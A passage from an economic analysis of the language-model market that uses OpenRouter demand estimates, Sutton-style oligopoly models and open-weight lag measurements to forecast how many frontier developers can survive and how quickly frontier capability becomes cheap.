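OpenRouter also sorts requests into twelve uses, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a capability coefficient for each. They measured how quickly frontier versions lost their share of tokens in each use, counting a version as frontier if it ranked in the top tenth of those available when it appeared.

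| Use | Share of classified tokens | Capability coefficient | Share multiple for one standard deviation | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.0 | 21 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 2.1 | 8 | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.2 | 9 | 29 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.5 | 5 | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.8 | 6 | no decay |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.5 | 2 | 37 weeks |

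Programming has the highest coefficient, which fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that programmers use the most capable models. Trivia has the lowest, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The standard errors are around 0.4 or 0.5, so the coefficients don't reliably rank the uses in between.

Translation is the odd case because its coefficient is similar to that of technology or science, yet frontier versions kept their share of translation tokens throughout the first year. This is probably because translation customers adopt new versions slowly. In 2026 the average translation token came from a version 25 weeks old, compared with 9 weeks in programming. Versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation tokens but only 0.2% of programming tokens. Translation customers evidently care about capability when they choose a model but take a long time to choose again. A forecaster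 who looked only at the steady share of frontier versions could wrongly conclude that these customers don't care about capability.

### Why an unchanged model loses its share

Across the whole marketplace, the median frontier version lost half its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and 96% within a year. Its parameters stayed the same and its price rarely changed. In the logit equation, a version's share depends on how it compares with the alternatives, so its share declines as they keep improving.

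If rivals improve at rate g, the equation implies that an unchanged version loses share at a rate of θ(1 − s)g. A typical frontier version had 1.6% of the market, so its predicted rate of decline is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.8 a year in logarithms, which is a fall of 94% in one year. Zhang and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the measured decay in the twelve uses. On average, measured decay was 0.96 times the prediction, and 1.03 times for versions released after the period used to estimate the coefficients. The formula works well on average but fails for translation.

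They also worked out who gained the share that frontier versions lost. Newer versions from other developers took 84% of it and newer versions from the same developer took 14%, while price cuts on older versions accounted for essentially none. The calculation needs a reference group of versions whose appeal stays constant, and they used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. With a minimum age between 12 and 45 weeks, the portion taken by other developers' newer versions ranges from 76% to 90%, but it falls to 53% with a minimum of 52 weeks. Frontier versions also lost share within individual applications, so the decline did not come from old applications losing business to new ones.

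The timing of releases is much weaker evidence. An incumbent's revenue share fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, and by about 21% in four-week periods without such a release. Comparable rivals arrived more than once every two weeks, so hardly any periods show what would have happened without them.

Fast decay doesn't show whether the market is concentrating or settling into tiers. The half-life for versions of all capabilities was thirteen weeks, almost the same as for frontier versions, so customers were replacing weak models about as quickly as strong ones. The decay would look similar whether they replaced a cheap model with another cheap model or moved up to the frontier. It also describes a version's share rather than its revenue, which matters for whether developers recover their training costs. The market's revenue grew about twelvefold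 over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before.

Better evidence of whether the market has tiers is which models a new release displaces. If the tiers were firm, a new cheap model would mainly take customers from other cheap models. Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern within applications and found that existing models close to the new one in capability lost no more than distant ones. The estimate is imprecise, and their data cover only the ten most-used models in each application, but the result doesn't support the idea that strong and weak models have separate markets.

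Fradkin found a different kind of grouping in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o did not obviously fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly reducing use of other cheap models, so it seems to have brought new work to the marketplace. The data cover only three months, but they suggest that some customers follow a brand from one version to the next. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such loyalty, they attributed about a third of a version's decline to newer models from the same developer, though rivals remained the larger cause.

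### How far to trust the price coefficient

Together, the two coefficients give a break-even premium, the price multiple at which a more capable model sells as many tokens as a weaker one. For a capability lead of one standard deviation, the multiple is e^(θ/λ), or about 53 with a θ of 2.74 and a λ of 0.69. The multiple is sensitive to the price coefficient, λ, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.07. At 1.07, the multiple falls by three quarters, to about 13.

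λ is the harder of the two to estimate. Ideally, economists would observe how customers respond when prices change for reasons unrelated to quality. But developers of closed models changed a version's list price in only 4.8% of months. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, an outside shock that shifts prices for reasons unrelated to quality. They first tried DeepSeek's release of two very cheap models in January 2025. But they got similar answers when they repeated the calculation for each of 26 eight-week windows, most of which had nothing to do with DeepSeek, so the method was picking up ordinary differences between cheap and expensive models. They also tried the cost of running models of a given size, but that didn't predict changes in a version's price over time.

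The figure of 0.69 therefore comes from comparing expensive models with cheap ones of similar measured capability. Expensive models probably have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, and these attract customers despite the price. If so, price deters customers more than the estimate implies, and the true coefficient is higher. Developers' pricing also suggests a higher coefficient. At 0.69, a developer that raised its price by 10% would lose less than 7% of its sales, so it would earn more revenue and spend less on computing. A profit-maximising company would keep raising its price until customers became more sensitive to it.

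Section 8 of the paper compares several other estimates. One uses versions whose list price changed. Customers took about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment, and after correcting for this delay, Zhang and colleagues got a coefficient of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49. Another uses profit margins, since a developer that can charge well above cost must have customers who are not very sensitive to price. The median margin in their data was 73%, which implies a coefficient of 1.39 if developers price each version separately, or 1.87 if they account for competition among their own versions. The relationship between price and capability across models implies a coefficient between 1.62 and 2.05.

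These estimates have problems too. Only 23 of the price changes were for closed models and at least 10%, and shares were already moving before them. The margin estimate comes from 43 open-weight models, whose costs can be roughly inferred from the cheapest outside host. Nobody outside the companies can observe margins on closed models, and a laboratory that keeps prices low to win customers would not follow the profit-maximising rule. Still, all the central estimates are above 0.69, as one would expect if that figure is biased toward zero.

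Changing λ while keeping θ at 2.74 exaggerates the effect on the premium. More capable models usually cost more, so if price deters customers more strongly than the main estimate implies, capability must also attract them more strongly to produce the observed shares. The paper's estimates are 0.92 for λ and 3.09 for θ with one set of instruments, and 1.25 and 3.59 with another, so θ rises by about 0.15 for each rise of 0.1 in λ. The last column of this table applies that relationship.

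| Basis for the price coefficient | λ | Break-even premium, θ fixed at 2.74 | Break-even premium, θ adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across models | 0.69 | 53 times | 53 times |
| Changes in a version's own price | 0.87 | 23 times | 32 times |
| Top of the 95% interval for the comparison across models | 1.07 | 13 times | 22 times |
| Profit margins, each version priced separately | 1.39 | 7 times | 15 times |
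| Profit margins, versions priced together | 1.87 | 4 times | 11 times |

A premium of 11 times and one of 53 times both sound large, but one standard deviation is about a year of frontier progress, and customers can usually find a cheap model that is closer than that. By spring 2026 the frontier was only 0.39 standard deviations ahead of the best open-weight model. Suppose a market has just two models, identical except that one has this lead and costs ten times as much. With the adjusted θ, the results are:

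| λ | Better model's share of tokens | Better model's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 37% | 86% |
| 1.07 | 24% | 76% |
| 1.87 | 7% | 44% |

The better model has less than half of the tokens in every row. Its share of spending drops below half once λ passes about 1.7, which separates the mixed outcome from the tiered one. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about tokens than about spending, at least if the better model continues to cost about ten times as much. If it cost only twice as much, it would have most of both tokens and spending at all of these values of λ.

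OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch models, because they only have to change one line of text. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to both price and capability. Other business customers probably respond less to either. The premium depends on the ratio of the price and capability coefficients, so it could be about right for the wider market even if both coefficients are too high, but the data can't confirm this. The nine-week half-life in programming is less likely than the premium to apply outside OpenRouter, because companies that have to test and approve each new model will switch more slowly.

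### Whether demand for capability saturates

The logit equation assumes that an extra standard deviation of capability is equally attractive however good models already are. If customers eventually have all the capability they can use, the capability coefficient should shrink as models improve. Zhang and colleagues found that it fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, while the price coefficient barely changed. The share multiple for one standard deviation fell from about 24 to 13.

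This is weak evidence of saturation. The standard errors are 0.68 and 0.30, so the fall could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think it is real, but they tentatively attribute it to coding agents, which came to dominate the market and concentrated on a few frontier versions with similar capability. Among the five largest paid versions, the standard deviation of capability fell from 0.40 to 0.28. Customers may care about capability as much as ever but see less difference between the leading models.

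The coefficients for individual uses appear to fall much further when later data are included, from 3.0 to 1.9 for programming and from 1.8 to 0.2 for translation. But the later tables list only the fifty largest models in each use. They leave out weak models that few people chose, which makes capability seem to matter less than it does. The low coefficient for trivia is more reliable because it comes from the earlier, complete tables. Most models can answer trivia questions, so a better model adds little.

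Price data suggest, by contrast, that customers keep paying for better models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fell by 71% a year. Prices of existing versions hardly fell, so almost all of the decline came from new versions that offered more for the money. Yet the average price customers paid for a token fell by only 17% a year. Customers who were satisfied with last year's quality could have cut their price per token by 71%. On average, they instead spent most of that potential saving on better models, buying tokens that would have cost 2.9 times as much as the previous year's at constant prices. Programming makes up half of the market, so this average could hide smaller uses in which customers are already satisfied with existing quality.

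*State of AI* (2026), the study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also finds many customers willing to pay more for quality. Companies with critical tasks accept high prices, while hobbyists and developers running routine jobs use cheap models. Some open-weight models get little use even when they're nearly free, because developers don't find them reliable enough. This suggests that a low price can't make up for quality below a certain level. But the study mostly compares models that differ in both price and quality, so it has the same weakness as the 0.69 estimate.

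The O-ring model helps explain how some tasks can saturate while overall demand for capability keeps growing. For a job of 100 steps, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% per step increases the success rate from 90% to 99%, which many customers would hardly notice. For a job of 1,000 steps, the same improvement raises it from 37% to 90%. Kremer shows that more skilled workers take on production processes with more steps, and customers similarly seem to be giving AI models longer jobs as the models improve. Among coding agents on OpenRouter, the average request nearly tripled, from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Agents resend some of that text, so the work itself may have grown by less.

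Demand at the frontier therefore depends on whether customers find longer and harder jobs as quickly as the old ones become easy. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating demand for each kind of work separately and then changing their mix. In the two-model market above, the paper's coefficients for individual uses give the better model 54% of programming tokens but only 30% of trivia tokens. Both shares are probably too high, because they use a price coefficient of 0.45, which is probably too low for the same reason as 0.69. Still, because the better model has a larger share of programming, the frontier's overall share would grow if programming grew faster than other work, even if no customer's preferences changed.

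## Estimating how many developers can stay at the frontier

A frontier developer pays to develop a model before it can sell access to it, and most of that spending is a sunk cost, which it can't recover if the model fails. Even a successful model loses most of its share within a year, so the developer has to keep spending on new ones. The number of developers at the frontier therefore depends on how many can recover their costs from customers. In some industries, the number of companies that can do this doesn't grow with the market.

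### Natural oligopoly

In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) modelled a market in which each customer buys one unit of a product or none, and all customers agree on which products are better. A customer with income Y who buys a product of quality u at price p gets a benefit of u × (Y − p), so richer customers will pay more for quality. Shaked and Sutton asked what customers would choose if every product sold at its variable cost, the cost of making one more unit.

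Suppose incomes range from $50 to $100. A basic product of quality 1 costs $1 to make, and a better one of quality 2 costs $2. If both sell at cost, the poorest customer gets a benefit of 49 from the basic product and 96 from the better one, and everyone richer also prefers the better one. If the better product instead cost $40 to make, the poorest customer would get 49 from the basic product and only 20 from the better one, while the richest would get 99 and 120. Customers with incomes above $79 would then buy the better product, and those with lower incomes would buy the basic one.

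When customers split in this way, the market can support any number of firms, because each can find a quality that suits some group best. When all customers would choose the better product if every product sold at cost, competition among the best few firms pushes prices so low that nobody would buy a worse product even at cost. Shaked and Sutton proved that only a limited number of firms can then charge more than their variable cost. The limit depends on customers' tastes and incomes, and neither a larger market nor lower fixed costs can raise it. They called such a market a natural oligopoly and expected to find it where better quality comes mainly from research, since the cost per unit then rises slowly with quality and may even fall.

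A natural oligopoly can still include cheap products. Any number of firms can sell the same basic product at cost while a few sell better ones. The market for language models looks much like this, with many companies hosting the same open-weight models and a handful of developers selling closed ones. The resemblance is imperfect because hosts have fixed costs and can't survive for long on prices that cover only their variable costs. The limit also applies when each firm sells several products, so a few developers could supply every tier.

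The limit depends on how much customers differ. If production were free and some customers had almost no money, a new firm could always enter with a worse product for poorer customers, so there would be no limit on the number of firms.

### When the cost of entry is set

To put a number on the limit, a forecaster can use the model in Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007), a book first published in 1991. It starts with the ordinary case, in which every firm pays the same set cost F to enter. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, work through the steps. Customers spend a total of S on identical products from N identical firms, and each firm decides how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. The price settles at N / (N − 1) times the variable cost, which leads to the number of firms as follows:

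- Each firm's sales are S / N.
- Each firm keeps 1 / N of its sales after variable costs.
- Its profit before the entry cost is therefore S / N².
- Firms enter until S / N² = F, so N = √(S / F).

If customers spend $100 billion a year and a firm must spend $1 billion a year to take part, the market supports ten firms. A market of $400 billion supports 20. The market has to quadruple for the number of firms to double, because each new firm takes sales from the others and also lowers the price.

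Duvall and Ford show that a market supports fewer firms when price competition is tougher. If tougher competition cut each firm's profit to a quarter of S / N², the $100 billion market would support five firms instead of ten. If firms always undercut each other until the price reached variable cost, only one could survive, because a second would never recover its entry cost. A price war among frontier developers is therefore not evidence that many of them will stay at the frontier.

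### When developers choose how much to spend

Frontier developers choose how much to spend on a better model rather than paying a set fee, and they have reason to spend more when there are more sales to win. Sutton's second case allows for this. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) derives a version in which firms spend on research. A product of quality u has a fixed cost of u^β, and customers buy whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. The exponent β is the elasticity of fixed cost to quality, so raising quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by about β%. With a β of 8, a 10% improvement slightly more than doubles the cost.

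Each firm compares what an improvement would earn with what it would cost:

- If one firm raises its quality by 1% and its rivals do nothing, its profit rises by about 1% of 2S(N − 1)² / N³.
- The improvement costs about 1% of βF.
- Firms keep improving until the two are equal, so F = 2S(N − 1)² / (βN³).
- As before, firms enter until F = S / N².

Setting the two expressions for F equal makes S cancel out:

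N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

This holds once the market is large enough for any fixed entry fee to be negligible. With a β of 8, N is 5.83, so five firms can cover their costs but six would fall just short, each earning 2.8% of S and spending 2.9%. A β of 4 gives 3.7 firms and a β of 16 gives 9.9. The number rises with β because firms spend less on quality when it is more expensive to improve.

The following table compares a set entry cost of $3 billion with spending that firms choose:

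| Market size | Firms with a set cost of $3 billion | Firms with chosen spending (β = 8) | Chosen spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5.8 | 5.8 | $2.9 billion |
| $400 billion | 11.5 | 5.8 | $11.8 billion |
| $1,600 billion | 23.1 | 5.8 | $47.1 billion |

In the chosen-spending case, firms spend the extra revenue from a larger market on better products, and a newcomer has to match that spending. Customers can still benefit. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, simulated a market in which growth reduces the number of firms once they begin to compete on quality. With their formulas and numbers, quadrupling the market from that point cuts the number of firms from 3.1 to 2.7 and raises the price by about 8%, but roughly doubles quality.

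### Newspapers, restaurants and language models

The theory predicts that big markets will contain many firms only where quality is a variable cost. *Product quality and market size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2010) tested this by comparing restaurants and daily newspapers in cities of different sizes. A restaurant improves a meal mostly by spending more on each plate, while a newspaper pays the same for an investigation whether ten thousand people read it or a million. In larger cities, restaurants covered a wider range of quality, whereas newspapers were better on average but offered little extra variety.

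Sutton's own evidence came from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Firms that sold products such as salt and sugar had little reason to advertise, and those industries could become fragmented in large countries. Markets for heavily advertised products stayed concentrated. The two studies support the theory across quite different industries, although neither covers an industry whose leading product becomes obsolete within months.

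Language models have both kinds of cost. Training is like reporting, because a developer pays for it once however many customers the model has. The computation used for each answer is like ingredients. Suppose a model charges $10 per million output tokens. A reply of 500 tokens costs half a cent, but if the model first uses 20,000 tokens to reason through the problem, the answer costs about 20 cents. Customers with hard problems will pay about forty times as much and others won't, so one trained model can serve several tiers.

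The prices of reasoning models are a limited guide to this variable cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that over four quarters these models were priced at an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models, but the ratio ranged from about one half to 83. The low came in early 2025 because DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens for its R1 model when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. The paper concludes that the premium came from market power rather than cost. That is probably right about the price per token, but a reasoning model also uses more tokens per answer, which raises the cost of producing each answer whatever the price per token.

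Better models do not always need more computation per token, either. According to the same paper, DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation about 18-fold. Across 18 models, a tenfold increase in training cost went with a price about 2.7 times higher. The sample is too small for a reliable figure, and the higher price could reflect larger models or higher margins. But the pattern suggests that variable cost rises much more slowly than fixed cost as models improve, which is the condition for a natural oligopoly. The most likely market structure is therefore a few frontier developers that each sell several grades of model.

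### When research leaks to rivals

Sutton's limit assumes that each firm keeps the benefits of its own spending, but AI developers often don't. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals can train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Senyuta and Žigić add such leaks to the model by letting each firm's product gain a fixed fraction of every other firm's improvements. Leaks weaken the incentive to spend, because rivals share the gains, and lower spending lets the market support more firms.

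With a β of 8, their equation gives these limits:

| Fraction of each improvement that leaks | Maximum number of firms in a large market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.10 | 10.6 |
| 0.15 | 20.2 |
| 0.20 or more | no limit |

In general, the limit disappears once the fraction reaches 2 / (2 + β). Even moderate leaks can therefore turn a natural oligopoly into a market open to many developers. Leaks also reduce total research spending, so the frontier would advance more slowly.

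Developers can respond to leaks with secrecy. When Senyuta and Žigić let firms in their model pay to stop leaks, the firms tolerated small leaks but blocked large ones, and the market became concentrated again. AI developers already keep the parameters of closed models secret, and some hide their models' full reasoning from customers. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how much still leaks despite these precautions. Leaks could also support many developers just behind the frontier without helping any of them reach it. The model excludes this possibility because all its firms end up with equal quality.

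### A rough calculation for language models

Nobody has measured β for language models. A simpler model in Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, makes it possible to use the demand estimates instead. The price is fixed, and each firm's share of sales depends on its spending A:

share = A^γ / (sum of A^γ over all firms)

The exponent γ measures how strongly customers respond to what the spending buys. In equilibrium, each firm spends a fraction γ(N − 1) / N of its gross profit, which is revenue minus variable costs. If γ is 1 or less, each firm always spends less than its full gross profit, so a growing market can keep adding firms. If γ is above 1, a large market supports at most γ / (γ − 1) firms.

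Polo's examples are about advertising, but the share formula has the same form as the logit equation that Zhang and colleagues estimated for OpenRouter. Suppose a developer must multiply its spending by m to build a model one standard deviation more capable than it otherwise would have been at that date. Then γ = θ / ln m, where θ is the capability coefficient. This table uses Zhang and colleagues' main estimate of 2.74 and values near the ends of its 95% confidence interval:

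| Extra spending for one standard deviation | θ = 2.0 | θ = 2.74 | θ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5.1 firms | 2.4 firms | fewer than 2 |
| 10 times | no limit | 6.3 firms | 2.9 firms |
| 20 times | no limit | no limit | 6.9 firms |

The middle cell matches the six or so firms in Sutton's example, but that is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The important result is that language models seem to be close to the boundary between a limited and an unlimited number of frontier developers. If a year's lead costs five times as much, the frontier supports two or three developers at the main estimate of θ, but if it costs twenty times as much, there is no limit.

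Other errors push the estimate in both directions. Customers outside OpenRouter probably respond less to capability, which would allow more developers. The published price coefficient is probably too low, which would make θ too low and the true number of developers smaller than estimated. The calculation also treats each developer as selling one model and ignores brand loyalty. It is more useful for showing how much the number of developers depends on m than for forecasting an exact number.

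### Firm sizes and chip factories

Another approach is to look at how other industries have turned out. In *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, Axtell (2001) used census data to show that the number of American firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. For every hundred firms with at least 100 employees, about ten have at least 1,000. In an exact Zipf distribution, the second-largest firm is half as big as the largest, and the third-largest is a third as big as the largest.

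If the 85 developers that Demirer and colleagues counted on OpenRouter followed this pattern, the top four would have 41% of the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the top four developers' share of the inference market at about 81% in early 2026, about twice what the pattern predicts. But Axtell's distribution pools every industry, so it can hold for the whole economy even when many individual industries have only a few large firms.

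The distribution of firm sizes may be more useful for describing AI's customers. Their budgets differ by several orders of magnitude, and Shaked and Sutton's limit on the number of sellers is higher when customers' willingness to pay varies widely. But a large company doesn't necessarily pay more per token than a small one, so firm size is only a rough guide to willingness to pay.

Chipmaking is the closest example of a tiered industry with enormous sunk costs. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips at or near the most advanced level, while many companies make older kinds for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost, but kept making chips with older processes. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 70% in the second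 quarter of 2025, with Samsung at about 7% and China's SMIC at about 5%. TSMC reported that processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of that year. Advanced chips can thus bring in most of the leader's revenue while older ones remain in wide use, much like the mixed outcome for AI.

The comparison with chipmaking fails in the lower tiers. An old chip factory can't make the newest chips, but it survives because its owner has already paid for the machines. Its output is limited, and a competitor would need to build another factory. A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so once its parameters are public, any company with suitable hardware can serve it. That makes it hard for developers to charge much for older models.

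Old models also lack the protection from newer competitors that old chip factories have. The chips that run last year's model can usually run this year's, so the old model isn't made cheaper by equipment that would otherwise sit idle. Switching models is easy, while a carmaker may have to redesign and retest a part to switch chips.

### What developers spend

The final training run is a small part of a frontier developer's spending. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, a 63-fold difference. The paper attributes the gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design, since the cost per operation was similar in China and the United States. But the two models differed in capability, and these figures leave out the research and failed experiments before each run.

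Those other costs are much larger. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. That is about twenty times the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. OpenAI's revenue in the same period was $4.3 billion. If variable costs had taken half of its revenue, OpenAI would have needed $13.4 billion in revenue to cover its research and development, about three times what it had.

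The models above assume that firms break even. OpenAI's accounts show that the frontier was far from breaking even in 2025, so the number of developers partly depended on how many could persuade investors to cover their losses. Those investments may have been reasonable, because a developer that expects its market to grow as fast as OpenRouter did should spend ahead of its revenue. If growth slows, some developers will have to cut spending or leave the frontier.

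A forecaster can use simple accounting to check an assumed number of frontier developers. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI and half of it is left after variable costs. If sellers of cheaper models receive 30% of that gross profit, frontier developers share $70 billion. If each spends $20 billion on development, that is enough for three developers, with $10 billion left over. It would be a mistake to double the market but keep development spending at $20 billion, because competition would probably push spending up too. Companies such as Google can also use profits from other businesses to stay at the frontier at a loss, and governments can pay for a national developer.

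### Computing power and algorithms

Access to chips may limit the number of frontier developers more than money does. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the total capacity available to each country's developers, some of whom rent chips elsewhere. Still, a gap that size would be hard to close with money alone, and it makes Chinese developers less likely to lead if progress depends mainly on computing power.

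Staying at the frontier may depend more on ideas than on compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how many operations these models used.

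Better algorithms make entry cheaper if they spread, because a rival can copy a method more easily than it can obtain a hundred thousand chips. But developers find those algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On his account, much of the fixed cost shifts from the final run to the research before it, but remains large. If a developer's lead consists mostly of methods, the number of rivals also depends heavily on how long it can keep those methods secret.

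### The case for even fewer developers

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect stronger concentration than Sutton's example implies. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argues that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Training is expensive, but serving another customer costs little by comparison, so the largest developer can spread its fixed cost over the most sales. One general model can also do work that would otherwise need many specialised ones.

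Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), acknowledges fierce competition among the leading developers but identifies two ways it could end. First, the market could tip, meaning an early lead becomes self-reinforcing. This might happen if a leader's customers supply data that improves its next model, or if its models speed up its own research. Second, a company that controls chips or cloud computing could favour its own models and make it harder for rivals to get what they need.

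High fixed costs alone do not produce a monopoly. Sutton's model has the same cost structure and still supports about six firms when β is 8, because each firm spends less than it would take to drive out the others. *Competition between AI Foundation Models* (Schrepel and Pentland, 2023) likewise describes strong competition among developers but warns that a handful of companies could still freeze the market.

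The record since then counts against early tipping, which would have increased the first leader's share. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, OpenAI's market share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% three years later, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. But the HHI fell by 1,343 points in the first year, 925 in the second and only 204 in the third. With the HHI already near the level of five equal firms, one would expect this slowdown if the number of developers were approaching a limit of about five or six, although three annual changes are too few to rule out a pause. The argument about self-improving research is also harder to test with these data, because AI was doing much less of that research for most of the period.

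### How the number affects the forecast

Three to seven frontier developers is a reasonable central range. It covers the results for β between about 3 and 10, and the 4.8 equal firms implied by the latest HHI. There could be more than seven if secrecy fails, or only one or two if a leader's research starts to compound.

Within that range, the exact number of developers has little effect on whether customers choose frontier models. In Sutton's model, three developers charge 50% more than variable cost and six charge 20% more, so going from three to six lowers the price by a fifth. In the earlier two-model market, where the better model costs ten times as much, that price cut would raise the better model's share of tokens from 37% to 41% at a price coefficient of 0.69.

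The effect could be larger if frontier margins are higher than the model implies. If frontier developers had the 73% margin that Zhang and colleagues estimated for open-weight models, and competition removed all of it while the cheap model's price stayed the same, the better model's share would reach 59%. But developers selling at variable cost would have nothing left to pay for the next model, so prices could stay that low only if investors or another business covered the loss.

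## Estimating how long the best models take to become cheap and widely available

In the two-model market, the better model was 0.39 standard deviations ahead and cost ten times as much. Both figures depend on how quickly other developers match a frontier model and how quickly the price of its capability falls. A lag is the time one group of models takes to reach a level of capability that another group has already reached. When lags are short, customers who wait a few months can buy the capability of today's best model for much less.

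New capabilities tend to spread in steps. A developer trains a model that only its own staff can use, may then let selected outsiders try it, and later sells it to everyone. Another developer later publishes the parameters of an equally capable model, and eventually a model small enough for a laptop or phone matches it. Researchers have measured how long the step from public frontier models to open-weight ones takes far more carefully than they have measured the other steps.

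### The open-weight lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a public closed model first reached at least an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's developer published its parameters. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed to keep the same scale over time. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The current open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on November 4, 2026.

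Launch-day figures understate how far behind open-weight models are, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If open-weight models were always 64 days behind at launch and came out 100 days apart, they would be 114 days behind on average. That average reflects what customers can download on a typical day better than the launch-day figure does.

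Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated three months. The newer estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

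The answer depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI refitted its index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months, which is closer to what a buyer would mean by catching up. The size of the gap also supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year Epoch finds the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

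Lags also differ between abilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer such simulations, and can't tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. But if open-weight models are further behind on long tasks, they are further behind on the work that gives customers the most reason to pay for frontier models.

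Later tests give similar figures. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open-weight model released in November performs about as well as a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index and estimates a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a model seven months behind could be missing most of the gain.

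Follower models may also look closer to the frontier than they are because their developers tune them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The sample is only about 110 results, and the private benchmarks may test harder things. Still, Epoch cites weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason to think its own estimate is too short. Developers' announcements need even more caution. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, so whether it appears to match the frontier depends on the rival chosen as well as the tests.

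A reasonable central estimate for general capability is four to six months. For long tasks, or work unlike the public benchmarks, six to ten months is a safer estimate.

### Laptops and phones

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but at 2.8 trillion parameters it is too large for almost anyone to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch studied models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. They had at most 40 billion parameters, a seventieth as many as Kimi K3. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the study, these models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that the practical lag may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

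The evidence for phones is more limited. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 23 months after GPT-4o's release. This result is little help in judging whether a phone can do the long agentic work that customers now buy from frontier developers. Two years is therefore a plausible lag for simple tasks but probably too short for the rest.

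### Models that the public cannot use

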